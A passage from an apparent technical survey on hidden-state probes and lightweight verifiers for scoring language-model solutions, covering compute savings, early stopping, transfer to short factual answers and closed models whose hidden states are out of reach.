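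The other published figures also cover only scoring. *HSRM* estimates that its verifier needs roughly five orders of magnitude fewer operations per solution than the 7-billion-parameter reward model, and Guo and colleagues measured reductions of several orders of magnitude in both time and operations. HSRM's weights also take up only 4 to 7 megabytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the reward model, so the verifier doesn't need a second GPU.

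People may draw more samples if scoring them takes little compute, but the gain in accuracy can be too small to justify the extra generation. When *HSRM* increased the pool from 8 to 64 solutions, which required eight times as much generation, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points across eight combinations of model and dataset.

### Stopping early

The larger savings come from generating fewer solutions. Vilas and colleagues sample solutions one at a time and return the first whose latent-trajectory signal passes a threshold set on labelled problems. If none of five solutions passes, they take a majority vote. Across three models and three tests, this used an average of 48% fewer tokens than always voting over five, ranging from 14% to 70%. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.64 points.

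The token savings are better established than the accuracy gain, most of which comes from a competition with only 30 problems. The published differences average out to a gain of 5.6 points on the competition, 1.6 on route-planning problems and 0.2 on 198 graduate-level science questions. For Qwen3-14B, the gain on the competition was 9 to 14 points, or about three or four problems. Choosing the shortest of five solutions gained 10 points in the same test. Across all the tests, however, that rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so length can't explain the whole result.

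For early stopping, a score only has to show which problems are easy for the model, so pooled AUROC is a better guide than for reranking. Piotrowski and colleagues also use LiLaVe for early stopping. Their system generates one greedy solution and samples more for a vote only if the score is low. On the two datasets they show, this beat an ordinary vote over a wide range of budgets.

Weak solutions can also be stopped before they are finished. Vilas and colleagues started five solutions, chose one after 2,000 tokens by running a small classifier on the signals, and abandoned the other four. This saved 61% of the tokens on average, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than with the vote.

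A simpler rule, which needs no hidden states, is to draw a few answers and continue only if they disagree. If a system stops when its first four answers match and otherwise continues to thirty, and 60% of questions stop early, it draws an average of 14.4 samples per question, less than half of thirty. Stopping early loses little accuracy when the model is usually right. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), on grade-school maths problems where most of 32 samples were correct, a vote chose correctly 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% for a learned verifier that doesn't use hidden states.

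However, this rule stops sampling on the questions where a probe could help most. For the question about the Welsh World Heritage town, the right answer, "Blaenavon", appeared only once in thirty answers. The first four answers would all be "Caerleon" 87% of the time, and the system would then stop before sampling the right answer. A better rule for a probe might be to stop only if the answers agree and the probe gives them a high score. That still fails when the model is confidently wrong, and it needs testing on factual questions.

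### Why these results may not hold for short factual answers

A bare name such as "Blaenavon" shows no working for a verifier to check for flaws. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, *HSRM* ranked its maths solutions much better using only the text after the reasoning (a within-question AUROC of 0.884) than using the reasoning as well (0.672). But that text was still a multi-step written solution.

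Signals don't always transfer even within maths. LiLaVe had an AUROC of 0.93 on linear equations when trained on them, but 0.53, barely above chance, when trained on competition problems.

There is also much less computation to save on short answers. All thirty P(True) checks in the short-answer example take 38 trillion operations without any caching, about half as many as writing a single 5,000-token solution. Cutting off a ten-token answer halfway saves almost nothing.

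The closest evidence comes from Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, who trained a probe on maths and tested it on two sets of general-knowledge questions. It detected wrong reasoning steps about as well as the best reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, slightly worse on one set and slightly better on the other. This suggests that some of the signal carries over to questions that need factual knowledge. But the probed model wrote out its reasoning, and detecting a wrong step is a different task from choosing between two answers that are only names.

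### Models whose hidden states are out of reach

The company that runs a closed model can use a probe on it, but its customers normally can't. Guo and colleagues trained a version of SWIFT on output logits, which some services have partly exposed, instead of hidden states. On competition maths, this version averaged 52.8%, about the same as the best existing reward model but 4.7 points below the hidden-state version. They tested it on open models, and a service that returns probabilities for only a few tokens would give it less information.

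Customers can also have an open model read the closed model's answers and apply a probe to the open model's hidden states. Piotrowski and colleagues tested a version of this by scoring solutions from Phi-3.5-mini with Llama 3.1 8B. Across five maths datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.02 lower to 0.04 higher than with Phi's own hidden states. This method requires an extra pass for every answer, and the probe's scores depend on what the open model can recognise. That may be enough for checking algebra, but if the answer is an obscure fact that only the larger model has learned, a small open model may be unable to tell the right name from a wrong one.
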